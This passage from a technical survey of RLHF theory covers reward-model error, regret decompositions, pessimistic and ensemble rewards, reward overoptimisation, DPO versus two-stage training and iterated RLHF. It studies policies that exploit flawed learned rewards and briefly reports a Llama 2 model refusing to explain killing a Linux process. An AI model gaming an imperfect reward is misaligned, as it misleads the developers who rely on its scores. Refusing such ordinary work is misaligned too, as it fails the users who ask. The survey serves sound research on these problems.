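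*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra) reports that reward models typically reach at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out preferences. It uses the term objective mismatch for the assumption that a higher reward-model score means a better model in use. Reward training, policy training and final evaluation each optimise or measure a different number, and nothing guarantees that the three move together. One example is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because it confused ending a program with killing a living thing.

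Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of reward differences. Learned rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0 rank A, B and C perfectly, yet the best policy for those rewards has a regret of 0.109, barely better than no training. Rewards of 1, 2 and 1.5 wrongly rank C above A, but the regret is only 0.014.

Small differences in learned reward also slow training. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, the first step changes each response's score in proportion to how far its learned reward is from the average. Rewards a tenth the size therefore move the policy a tenth as far per step, and a run of fixed length ends well short of the optimum. Rescaling all rewards fixes this if the differences are too small on every prompt, but not if they are too small on only some prompts.

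### Where the errors come from

The running example can isolate five sources of error. In each row below, everything else is correct.

| Source | Case | Regret | Would more labels help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodelled label noise | People answer at random 10% of the time; unlimited labels compare A with B and A with C | 0.002 | No |
| Finite data | 100 labels compare A with B | 0.006 on average | Yes |
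| Poor coverage | One label involves C, which happens to beat B | 1.496 | Only labels that involve C |
| Limited model class | The reward model cannot tell B from C | 0.035 | No |
| Incomplete optimisation | Training makes half of the intended change in log probabilities | 0.033 | No |

If the choice model describes label noise correctly, the noise only raises the number of labels needed. The first row covers noise that the model leaves out, which is one of the choice-model errors already discussed.

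The coverage row shows how C could get a reward of 5. C beats B by chance 12% of the time. If one such win is the only label on C, maximum likelihood pushes C's reward up to the developer's limit, which is 5 here. Gaps in coverage are easy to miss because random sampling looks fair. Ten random pairs from the reference policy leave C out 44% of the time, and its reward then depends only on how the network generalises from A and B.

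These regrets are not additive. If C's learned reward is 5 and training also stops halfway, regret falls from 1.50 to 0.27. Stopping early increases regret when the learned reward is right but reduces it when the reward is badly wrong, so a developer who improves the optimiser without improving the reward may get a worse model.

### Two decompositions from 2026

Adding and subtracting the learned objective splits the regret of any policy π into three parts:

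Regret(π) = [ J(π⋆; r) − J(π⋆; r̂) ] + [ J(π⋆; r̂) − J(π; r̂) ] + [ J(π; r̂) − J(π; r) ].

The first bracket is the reward error on the best policy's responses, with the sign reversed. The middle bracket depends on how well training maximised the learned objective, and it cannot be positive if training fully succeeded. The last bracket is the reward error on the trained policy's own responses. In the example, the last bracket is 2.00, and the other two reduce the total to 1.50.

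Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound a quantity close to the last bracket: the gap between the objective that a developer measures for a policy and its true value. With n prompts, m responses to each and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(1 + 2βτ) · ( √(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nm) ) + κ√L + β · E|ℓ − ℓ_τ|.

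The first term is sampling error, which shrinks with more prompts and responses. In the second, L is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the kind of responses that people labelled, and κ measures how far the policy has moved away from them:

κ = √(1 + χ²), which is the root mean square of π(y)/π₀(y) over labelled responses

if the labelled responses came from π₀ and the prompts have not changed. The third term arises because many implementations clip the log ratio ℓ = log(π/π₀) to between −τ and τ for stability, which gives ℓ_τ. It does not shrink with more data.

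The second term is nearly exact in the example. The root mean squared error √L is 0.71 and κ is 2.91, so their product gives a bound of 2.06, and the actual gap is 2.00. Almost all of κ comes from C, whose probability rose from 2% to 40%. Clipping at τ = 2 would also understate the penalty by 0.40, because C's log ratio is about 3.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound regret itself, but assume that the true rewards are available during training. Write J_S for the average objective over the n training prompts, π_S for the trained policy and π_S⋆ for a policy at which the gradient of J_S is zero. Then regret is at most

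|J(π⋆) − J_S(π_S⋆)| + |J_S(π_S⋆) − J_S(π_S)| + |J_S(π_S) − J(π_S)|.

They call these parts concentration, optimisation and generalisation error. If the reward is linear in known features and the training prompts come to cover those features quickly enough, regret after T steps of gradient ascent on n prompts is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms. For stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt at a time, the first exponent becomes −1/8. The two terms would then match only after n⁴ steps, which is a trillion for 1,000 prompts, so the result shows how regret falls with more steps and prompts but is not useful for planning a training run.

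Neither paper covers all five sources. Tang and colleagues combine label noise, finite comparisons and a limited model class into a single number, L, which developers cannot observe. They do not examine how far the policy is from the best one. Li and colleagues treat optimisation in detail but leave out reward learning, so their analysis suits tasks with automatic checks better than learned rewards. Together, the two papers add finite prompts and clipping to the list.

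### When pessimism succeeds and maximum likelihood fails

More comparisons do not always correct a reward learned from data with poor coverage. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this with four responses whose rewards are linear in three features, with true weights −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The policy has no KL penalty and picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

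| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. Only the comparison with a₃ provides information about the first weight, and a₂ wins it with probability σ(−1) ≈ 27%. If it does and n is large, maximum likelihood almost certainly makes the first weight positive, so the policy picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 compared with a₄. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

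Their alternative is a pessimistic estimate. It considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the labels and scores a response by the lowest value it could have. Up to a small regularising term, the score is

ŵ · (φ − v) − c · √( (φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v) )

where ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, φ the response's features, Σ the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over the comparisons, c the width of the confidence region and v a baseline, explained below. With v = 0, a₁ and a₂ get a large deduction for relying on the first feature. The features of a₄ involve only the second weight, which n − 1 comparisons have measured, so its deduction is small. The loss now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

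The general guarantee has the same form. With d features, the loss is at most a constant times

√( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) · √( (φ⋆ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ⋆ − v) )

where φ⋆ is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses. The coverage condition is that the second factor stays bounded. The comparisons must cover what the best policy does, but they need not cover every other policy, because pessimism keeps the developer away from those. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for problems that meet the condition.

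The baseline v matters because comparisons measure only differences, so a response can be uncertain only relative to something else. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline. In their own construction that is a₂, which appears in every comparison. Relative to a₂, a₁ is well measured and a₄ is not, so with many labels the pessimistic rule picks a₁ and loses 1 every time, while maximum likelihood loses 1 only 27% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, since the coverage factor grows without limit for that baseline. The data barely show whether a₁ and a₂ are better than a₃ and a₄, so the pessimistic rule's choice between the two pairs depends on the baseline.

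Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for the KL penalty, which also keeps the policy near familiar responses. But the penalty is a crude form of pessimism, because it penalises a move towards a rare response equally whether people have compared that response a thousand times or never.

### Ensembles and effective rewards

Suppose again that C is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number, or effective reward, should stand in for such a distribution. They derive one pessimistic and one optimistic formula:

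pessimistic: −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ], and optimistic: β log E[ exp(r/β) ].

| Rule | Effective reward of C | Probability of C | Expected J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.007 | 1.498 |
| Pessimistic | 0.10 | 0.005 | 1.497 |
| Optimistic | 2.76 | 0.066 | 1.409 |

Only the mean follows from maximising expected J, by the separation argument. The other two need an extra premise.

The optimistic formula treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response counts as "optimal" and then conditions on having given an optimal response. Hahami and colleagues call this Bayesian-optimal under that assumption. But conditioning on success also changes the beliefs about the reward. Given that C succeeded, the probability that it is worth 5 rises from 10% to 94%, even though there is no new evidence about C. Choosing responses this way is wishful thinking, though a deliberate exploration bonus can have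 a similar effect for a good reason.

The pessimistic formula assumes that an adversary can replace the developer's beliefs with worse ones, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. In the example, the adversary lowers the chance that C is worth 5 from 10% to 0.07%. This makes sense if the stated beliefs are unreliable and errors tend to overstate the value of bad responses. There is no reason why the penalty for changing the beliefs should have the same coefficient β as the penalty for departing from the reference policy, and Hahami and colleagues say they use the same one for simplicity.

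In practice, the distribution often comes from an ensemble of separately trained reward models. Three existing ways of combining their scores are special or limiting cases of the pessimistic formula. The formula approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

If nine models give C a reward of 0 and one gives it 5, these rules return 0.5, 0 and −0.75. The last is lower than any model's score, and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this fault for small β. They still recommend that rule as the default for small ensembles, arguing that a handful of models is too few to estimate the rest of the distribution's shape. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71%.

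Plain averaging already removes most of the regret here. If C is really worth 0, an average of 0.5 gives a regret of 0.0008, compared with 1.50 for the one faulty model alone. But if all ten models mistakenly give C a 5, every rule returns 5. Models trained on the same comparisons from similar starting points may well share their mistakes.

### The cost of caution

Pessimism also means missing gains. If C is worth 5, a developer who plans for the lowest reward, and therefore treats C as worth 0, has a regret of 0.485. Minimax regret counts missed gains as losses, and its policy would have less than half that regret.

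Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this idea into a training method. They consider every reward whose differences from r̂, added up over the responses to a prompt, come to at most δ. The worst case for a given policy is that a single response deserves δ more than its learned reward, and the worst-case regret is

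δ + max over y of [ r̂(y) − δπ(y) ] − Σ π(y) r̂(y).

A policy reduces this by giving some probability to high-scoring responses that it would otherwise neglect, which the training algorithm encourages by adding a small bonus to the reward. The experiments used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of people. The method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Standard robust optimisation, which maximises the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79. A developer without a gold model would not know when to stop training to get these peak rewards.

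The method does not discount high scores, which is a weakness in the running example. Suppose C's learned reward is 5 and δ = 5, just large enough for the set of possible rewards to include the true reward. Without a KL penalty, minimising the worst-case regret gives C a probability of 80%, because the set also allows C's reward to be 10. Maximising the worst-case reward would give C at most 50%. Which kind of robustness is better therefore depends on whether the reward model mainly overrates bad responses or misses good ones.

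### Overoptimisation

Optimising harder against a fixed, imperfect reward can make the true reward rise at first and then fall. The running example shows this if C's learned reward stays at 5 and the developer lowers β:

| β | KL from reference | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.89 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 2.98 | 0.98 |
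| 0.5 | 3.51 | 4.83 | 0.10 |

At first the policy moves mainly from A to B, which is an improvement. It then moves mainly to C, and the learned reward rises throughout.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. They let a gold reward model supply the labels, trained other reward models on them, and tracked both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward gained by reinforcement learning fits

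R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates it, where a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. The gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and is gone at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty seems to have limited how far the policy travelled without improving its direction.

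They did not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

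σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The part with K limits how strongly a policy can favour good responses without moving far. The part with M follows from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of N normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A developer should therefore increase the KL budget only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by 37%.

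Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, then either picked the response with the highest learned reward among N of them or reweighted the responses by the exponential formula. The peak gold reward grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the growth is slow than that it follows √(log M). Because Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, the results do not show what more labels on the same prompts would achieve.

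The model's assumption of independent rewards is severe because it means that a label on one response provides no information about a similar one. The proof is still useful for understanding overoptimisation because its learned reward is the posterior mean. Any policy chosen from the same data therefore has an expected true reward equal to its expected learned reward, however hard the developer optimises.

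Overoptimisation is therefore a sign that the reward model does not output the posterior mean. After the single comparison in which C happened to beat B, a developer who had started with a 10% belief that C was worth 5 would put its mean reward at 2.35, while maximum likelihood would put it at the limit of 5. If C is worth 0, the regret is 0.06 with the posterior mean and 1.50 with maximum likelihood.

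## Optimising the policy directly from comparisons

Two-stage training fits a reward model only to supply scores for policy optimisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Under certain conditions, this gives exactly the policy that the two stages would produce. Much of the later theory concerns what happens when those conditions fail.

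### Deriving the objective

Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The normalising sum Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward differences that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log( π⋆(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π⋆(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ).

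In the running example with β = 1, the best policy raises the probability of B from 0.38 to 0.630 and lowers that of A from 0.60 to 0.366. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.505 for B and −0.495 for A. These differ by 1, which is the true difference in reward.

DPO puts the right-hand side into the likelihood of the labels in place of the reward difference, and searches over policies instead of rewards. It maximises

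Σ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ).

In the earlier example, where 73 of 100 labels were for B over A, the fitted log ratios differ by 0.995, and the odds of B to A rise from 0.63 to 1.71. Zeng and colleagues point out that the method is appealing in practice because the developer keeps no reward network in memory and generates no responses during training.

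DPO merges reward fitting and policy optimisation but not preference collection, so the developer still has to decide which pairs people should label. It also still fits by maximum likelihood, so it doesn't produce a posterior mean to base decisions on.

### What the equivalence assumes

Zeng and colleagues write the step before DPO as a two-level problem, in which one optimisation problem is constrained by the solution to another. The developer looks for the reward that makes the labels most probable, subject to the policy being the best one for that reward. DPO drops this constraint. Dropping it does not change the result if every policy under consideration is the best one for some reward under consideration. Otherwise, DPO can return policies that two-stage training never would.

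The equivalence is usually stated under four assumptions: the choice model is correct, the reward and policy classes match, the comparisons cover all responses, and both methods optimise exactly. The classes match when the reward model can express the same reward differences as the policy's log ratios.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two routes agree whether or not people follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite reward fits the comparisons best. Under that condition, a wrong choice model leads to the same error in both.

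### Responses that nobody compared

Zeng and colleagues give a case with three responses where coverage fails. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. Any policy that gives the second response zero probability and the first a positive probability minimises DPO's loss, even if it gives the third a probability of 0.99. Two-stage training cannot return such a policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that can produce a response the reference policy never produces.

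A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so that case is extreme. The two routes look more alike with the running example's reference policy. If people compare only A with B, DPO fixes the odds between them but not the probability of C. A policy with 4% on A, 6% on B and 90% on C fits the labels as well as any other, even though B, the preferred response, has fallen from 38% to 6%. A reward model fitted to the same labels could also give C any reward, and a reward of 7.6 would lead to the same policy.

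What happens to C then depends on how each network generalises and where training starts. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, gradient ascent from the reference policy would leave C's score unchanged, and C would stay at about 2%. A real network shares its parameters across responses, so training on A and B can move C in either direction. Two-stage training samples from the policy as it changes, so a drift towards C would show up in the samples and increase the KL penalty, whereas DPO's loss never includes C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes a corresponding difference in theory, where DPO needs comparisons that cover every policy it might return, while online reinforcement learning needs them to cover only the best policy.

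### Policies that cannot express the reward

Even complete coverage and unlimited labels are not enough if the policy class is too small. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove this with three responses whose rewards are equivalent to those of A, B and C. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

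e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B, and 1 for C.

It cannot raise B without lowering A. No value of θ matches all three reward differences, so DPO has to compromise, and it gives most weight to the pairs that people compared most often. If almost all comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets θ to match that difference and pushes B down, although B is the best response. For β = 1 the results are:

| Training | θ | Mean true reward | J |
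|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all labels on A and C | 1 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, nearly all labels on A and B | −0.5 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, nearly all labels on B and C | −2 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Two stages with the correct reward | −1.0 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

The two-stage result does not depend on the mix of labels, because a reward model that can express the true reward learns it from any mix that links all the responses. For DPO, the choice of comparisons here affects which policy it converges to, as well as how fast. The failure requires a lopsided mix. With equal numbers of all three pairs, DPO reaches a J of 1.11.

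AuxDPO, the remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable offset to the score of each response in the data. The offsets can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty restricts them to changes that, to a first approximation, do not affect which policy in the class is best. In the example, this gives θ = −0.5 whatever the mix. Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Two other direct methods reached about 32%. The tests did not include two-stage training, so they do not show how much of the gap AuxDPO closes.

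*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that more model capacity need not remove the problem. It distinguishes what a policy can express from what any score can represent. A larger network can come closer to the best-fitting set of scores, but neither DPO nor a Bradley-Terry reward model can reproduce pooled preferences that run in a cycle.

### Near-certain preferences

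The remaining premise, exact optimisation, can be harmful when there are few labels. If three people compare A with B, all three will choose B 39% of the time. A larger reward difference always fits such unanimous labels better, so DPO's optimum never answers A, whatever β is. If we ignore C, the policy therefore always answers B, and its regret is the 0.462 computed earlier.

In theory, two-stage training has the same optimum as DPO. Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage training is safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit. If the learned reward difference stopped at 2, the regret would be about 0.09. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it relies on early stopping.

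To analyse this, Azar and colleagues define a family of objectives called ΨPO (Psi-PO):

max over π of E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that supplied the compared responses, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Choosing Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)) turns a Bradley-Terry probability back into a reward difference, which gives the standard objective. This function is very steep near certainty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the objective, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, and reaching 100% adds an infinite amount, which no KL penalty can offset.

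Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses Ψ(q) = q, so the gain from winning is bounded. Its loss for one comparison is

( log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) − 1/(2β) )².

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log ratios grows, while IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is 1/(2β). If two responses have equal reference probabilities and everyone prefers the first, IPO gives the first a probability of 62% when β = 1 and 51% when β = 10, while DPO gives it 100% in both cases. Azar and colleagues confirmed this pattern by training small policies over three responses with one label per pair. DPO always converged to a single response, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large.

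IPO also changes the policy's objective to maximising the chance of beating a response from μ, so the objective depends on which responses people saw. In the running example, with comparisons drawn from the reference policy and β = 1, IPO gives B a probability of only 44% and has a regret of 0.080. Most of this regret comes from a difference in scale, because the chance of winning varies less than the reward. With β = 0.23, IPO almost exactly recovers the best policy. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO therefore has to choose β again.

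### Which errors favour which route

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, sort the cases by what each model can express. They assume Bradley-Terry choices, unlimited labels and exact optimisation, and compare the resulting policies by J:

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
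| Yes | Yes | Both routes reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two stages do at least as well |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well |
| No | No | Either can win; equal if the classes match |

Gopalan and colleagues' example belongs in the second row. The third row is illustrated by the earlier reward model that could not distinguish B from C, which led to a regret of 0.035. A policy that can distinguish them, trained with DPO on the same labels, would have no regret. Shi and colleagues also show that drawing new pairs from the current policy during DPO training does not always close the gap in the second row, even with a carefully designed sampler.

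They tested these predictions on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with another GPT-2 model as the true reward. The direct method was online DPO. Two-stage training did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, while DPO did better when they instead froze most of the reward model.

The second row is probably the more common one for language models, because a policy has more to learn than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to know how well the response is likely to continue. Suppose B and C begin with the same token and A with another. The value of that shared token is

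β log E[ exp(r/β) ]

averaged over the ways in which the reference policy continues it. This is 1.96 in the running example, where the reference policy nearly always continues to B. If it continued to C half the time, the value would be 1.43, although no response's reward had changed. DPO has to learn this mixture of the reward and the reference policy's habits from the same labels that a reward model uses to learn the reward alone.

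Nika and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, turn the difference in difficulty into numbers of labels. They assume rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to the normalising constant. In Shi and colleagues' summary, the shortfall in true reward after n labels is of order

√(d_R / n) for two stages, and d_P / n for DPO.

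With 100 reward features and 1,000 policy features, DPO would overtake two-stage training after 10,000 labels, ignoring constants. Nika and colleagues expect language models to fall below this threshold. The different powers of n matter less than the feature dimensions, because the two bounds depend on n in the same way once β is tuned for DPO. If both methods use the same features and the same β, they solve the same regression, so neither needs fewer labels. When the true reward is not linear, two-stage training has a constant error that more data cannot remove, while a suitable β can control the corresponding term for DPO.

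Shi and colleagues find that DPO can be less accurate than reward learning even when both models have d features and can express the truth. In their task a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its features. Reward learning can use this sparsity to reach a squared error of order k log d / n. In DPO the first token's value also includes the reward likely to follow from the second, which depends on all the features, so the error is of order d / n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

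Shi and colleagues' theorem does not establish an advantage for a method that anyone would run at scale. The better rate requires a search for the few relevant features that is computationally hard in general, and the practical version has a guarantee of only √(k log d / n). They prove the lower bound for DPO when n is at least of order d², and in that range the practical guarantee is weaker than d / n. Their experiments give some support for an advantage in practice. With 1,000 to 9,000 labels about safety or overall quality, a separate reward model measured reward better than DPO's log ratios did, and the gap widened as labels became scarcer.

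### Why two stages often do better

Early comparisons of DPO and PPO seemed to contradict each other. DPO could beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' original 2023 tests, but Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model. In a 2024 study cited by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged answers on Anthropic's comparison data. PPO won 42% of the time and DPO 30%, and the rest were ties. Another study from that year found that PPO could win if its reward model was good. These results fit Shi and colleagues' table, though the models are now old. In 2026, Razin and colleagues tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and also found that DPO learned the reward less well than a separate reward model did.

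The advantage is still puzzling when the reward model and the policy are the same network trained on the same labels, because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it was trained on. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that training a reward model first gains nothing if the reward and policy classes match and optimisation is exact. They then ran the experiment as close to those conditions as they could.

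Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons. For the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. They used the DPO loss for both routes, so PPO cannot explain any difference. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the direct route's, and the gap was about the same with smaller fractions of the data.

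Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the explanation that extra samples simply made optimisation easier. The reward models' advantage persisted when all the comparisons came from one policy, which counts against the explanation that they merely made better use of varied data. Both routes also used the same form of regularisation, so a difference in its form can't explain the advantage.

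Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward is easier to learn than the policy, because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Networks tend to find simple functions from limited data, so the first stage finds a simple reward, and the second considers only policies that are best for simple rewards. DPO drops this constraint, and although a developer could in principle add it back, the only known convenient way is to train a reward model first. In line with this explanation, the reward model predicted held-out preferences better than the policy's log ratios did, and a much smaller reward model was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries.

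They also tested two cases where judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one. The two-stage route gained about 1 point at most when summaries had only two words, and nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary. The two-word result is better evidence for this explanation, because a reward model without access to the reference summary would be a poor guide to ROUGE-L under almost any explanation.

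The explanation also implies that the gap should close with enough comparisons, since unlimited labels would determine the policy completely. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of the gap closing in their data, which may have been too small. They expect the advantage of two stages to grow in long conversations and agent tasks, where acting well takes much more planning than recognising a good result.

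## When the policy generates the data that trains its reward

The separation argument relied on the premise that the labels do not depend on the policy. That premise fails in iterated RLHF, where developers collect labels on the current policy's responses, refit the reward to them and train the policy again.

### Two ways to order the problem

Write L(π, r) for the expected Bradley-Terry loss (the negative log-likelihood of a label) when r is the reward and π produces the pairs that people compare. A two-level problem arises when we choose either r or π while allowing for how the other will respond. The reward can come first,

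min over r of L(π_r, r), where π_r maximises J(π; r),

or the policy can,

max over π of J(π; r_π), where r_π minimises L(π, r).

In *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) and *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), the developer picks a reward while anticipating which policy it will produce, and policy optimisation treats that reward as fixed. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reverses these roles. Policy optimisation anticipates how developers will refit the reward, and reward learning fits whatever data arrive. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan describe this as a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader, here the policy, commits to a choice and a follower responds. The anticipation is part of the training objective, so the language model does not have to reason about its own training.

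In ordinary iterated RLHF, neither policy training nor reward learning accounts for its effect on the other. If the process converges, it reaches a reward that stays the same after another round of policy training, labelling and refitting. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) notes that this is a case of performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later face. It adds that policy optimisation can violate a condition of the known convergence theorem, which requires the data to change only gradually with the reward. In the exact solution, a response's probability changes by π(1 − π)/β per unit of reward, so a small β makes the process less stable. A stable reward can also be wrong in practice. If C were really worth 5 but its learned reward were 0, the policy would answer C 0.4% of the time and few new labels would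 reveal the mistake.

With unlimited labels on all responses and a reward model that can express the true reward, the policy has no influence on the refit, so putting the policy first gives the ordinary problem again. Putting the reward first gives a different problem, even in a small example. Without C, each pair consists of two draws from A and B. Sometimes both draws are the same response, and the label is then a coin toss that no reward can predict. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B produces fewer such pairs and so a lower loss. Shrinking the reward gap between A and B brings the policy closer to an even split, so the reward with the lowest two-level loss puts B only about 0.89 above A, instead of the true 1. The regret is only about 0.0015, but more labels would not remove it.

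### Choosing the reward first

In PARL, the gradient for the reward has two parts, one that improves the fit to the current labels and one that accounts for how a change in the reward changes the policy, and with it the pairs that people will see. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that earlier methods leave out the second part. Computing it requires the derivative of the best policy with respect to the reward, so they assume that each reward has a unique best policy. On simulated robot tasks, their method needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods.

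The derivative involves inverting a very large matrix, which is impractical for a language model. SAIL avoids the inversion by using the identity behind DPO to search over policies alone. The resulting gradient is DPO's plus a term that makes pairs more probable when the policy's implied reward predicts their labels well. Ding and colleagues interpret this term as exploration, since it favours pairs of clearly different responses. The same term caused the bias in the calculation above.

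They tested three versions on a model with half a billion parameters:

| Version | Gain in win rate over DPO (points) | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Existing responses, some labels from the policy itself | 3.9 | 12% |
| New responses, labels from the policy itself | 11.6 | 86% |
| New responses, labels from a separate reward model | 11.4 | 189% |

With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the three versions reached win rates of 36.4%, 50.4% and 47.2% against the preferred responses in the dataset, compared with 39.1% for DPO. New responses seem to matter most, but DPO used only the fixed dataset, so the comparison doesn't separate their benefit from that of the extra gradient term. When the policy supplies its own labels, its mistakes also enter the data. Training became unstable when these labels made up more than about 30% of the mixture.

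### The gradient when the policy leads

Let θ be the policy's parameters and w the reward model's. Write w⋆(θ) for the parameters that minimise the fitting loss L(θ, w) on the policy's responses. The policy's objective is F(θ) = J(θ, w⋆(θ)), where J uses the learned reward. By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + gᵀ · dw⋆/dθ, where g = ∂J/∂w.

To find dw⋆/dθ, note that the slope ∂L/∂w is zero at w⋆(θ) for every θ. Differentiating that condition with respect to θ gives

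H · dw⋆/dθ + M = 0, where H = ∂²L/∂w² and M = ∂²L/∂w∂θ.

Solving for dw⋆/dθ and substituting gives

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ − gᵀ H⁻¹ M.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest the parameter-steering term. Each of its factors has a plain meaning:

- g is how much the policy's average learned reward would rise if each reward parameter increased slightly.
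- H is the curvature of the fitting loss. Where it is large, the data hold a parameter firmly in place, and its inverse is small.
- M is how a change in the policy alters the pull of the data on the reward parameters.

The KL penalty doesn't appear in g because it does not depend on the reward.

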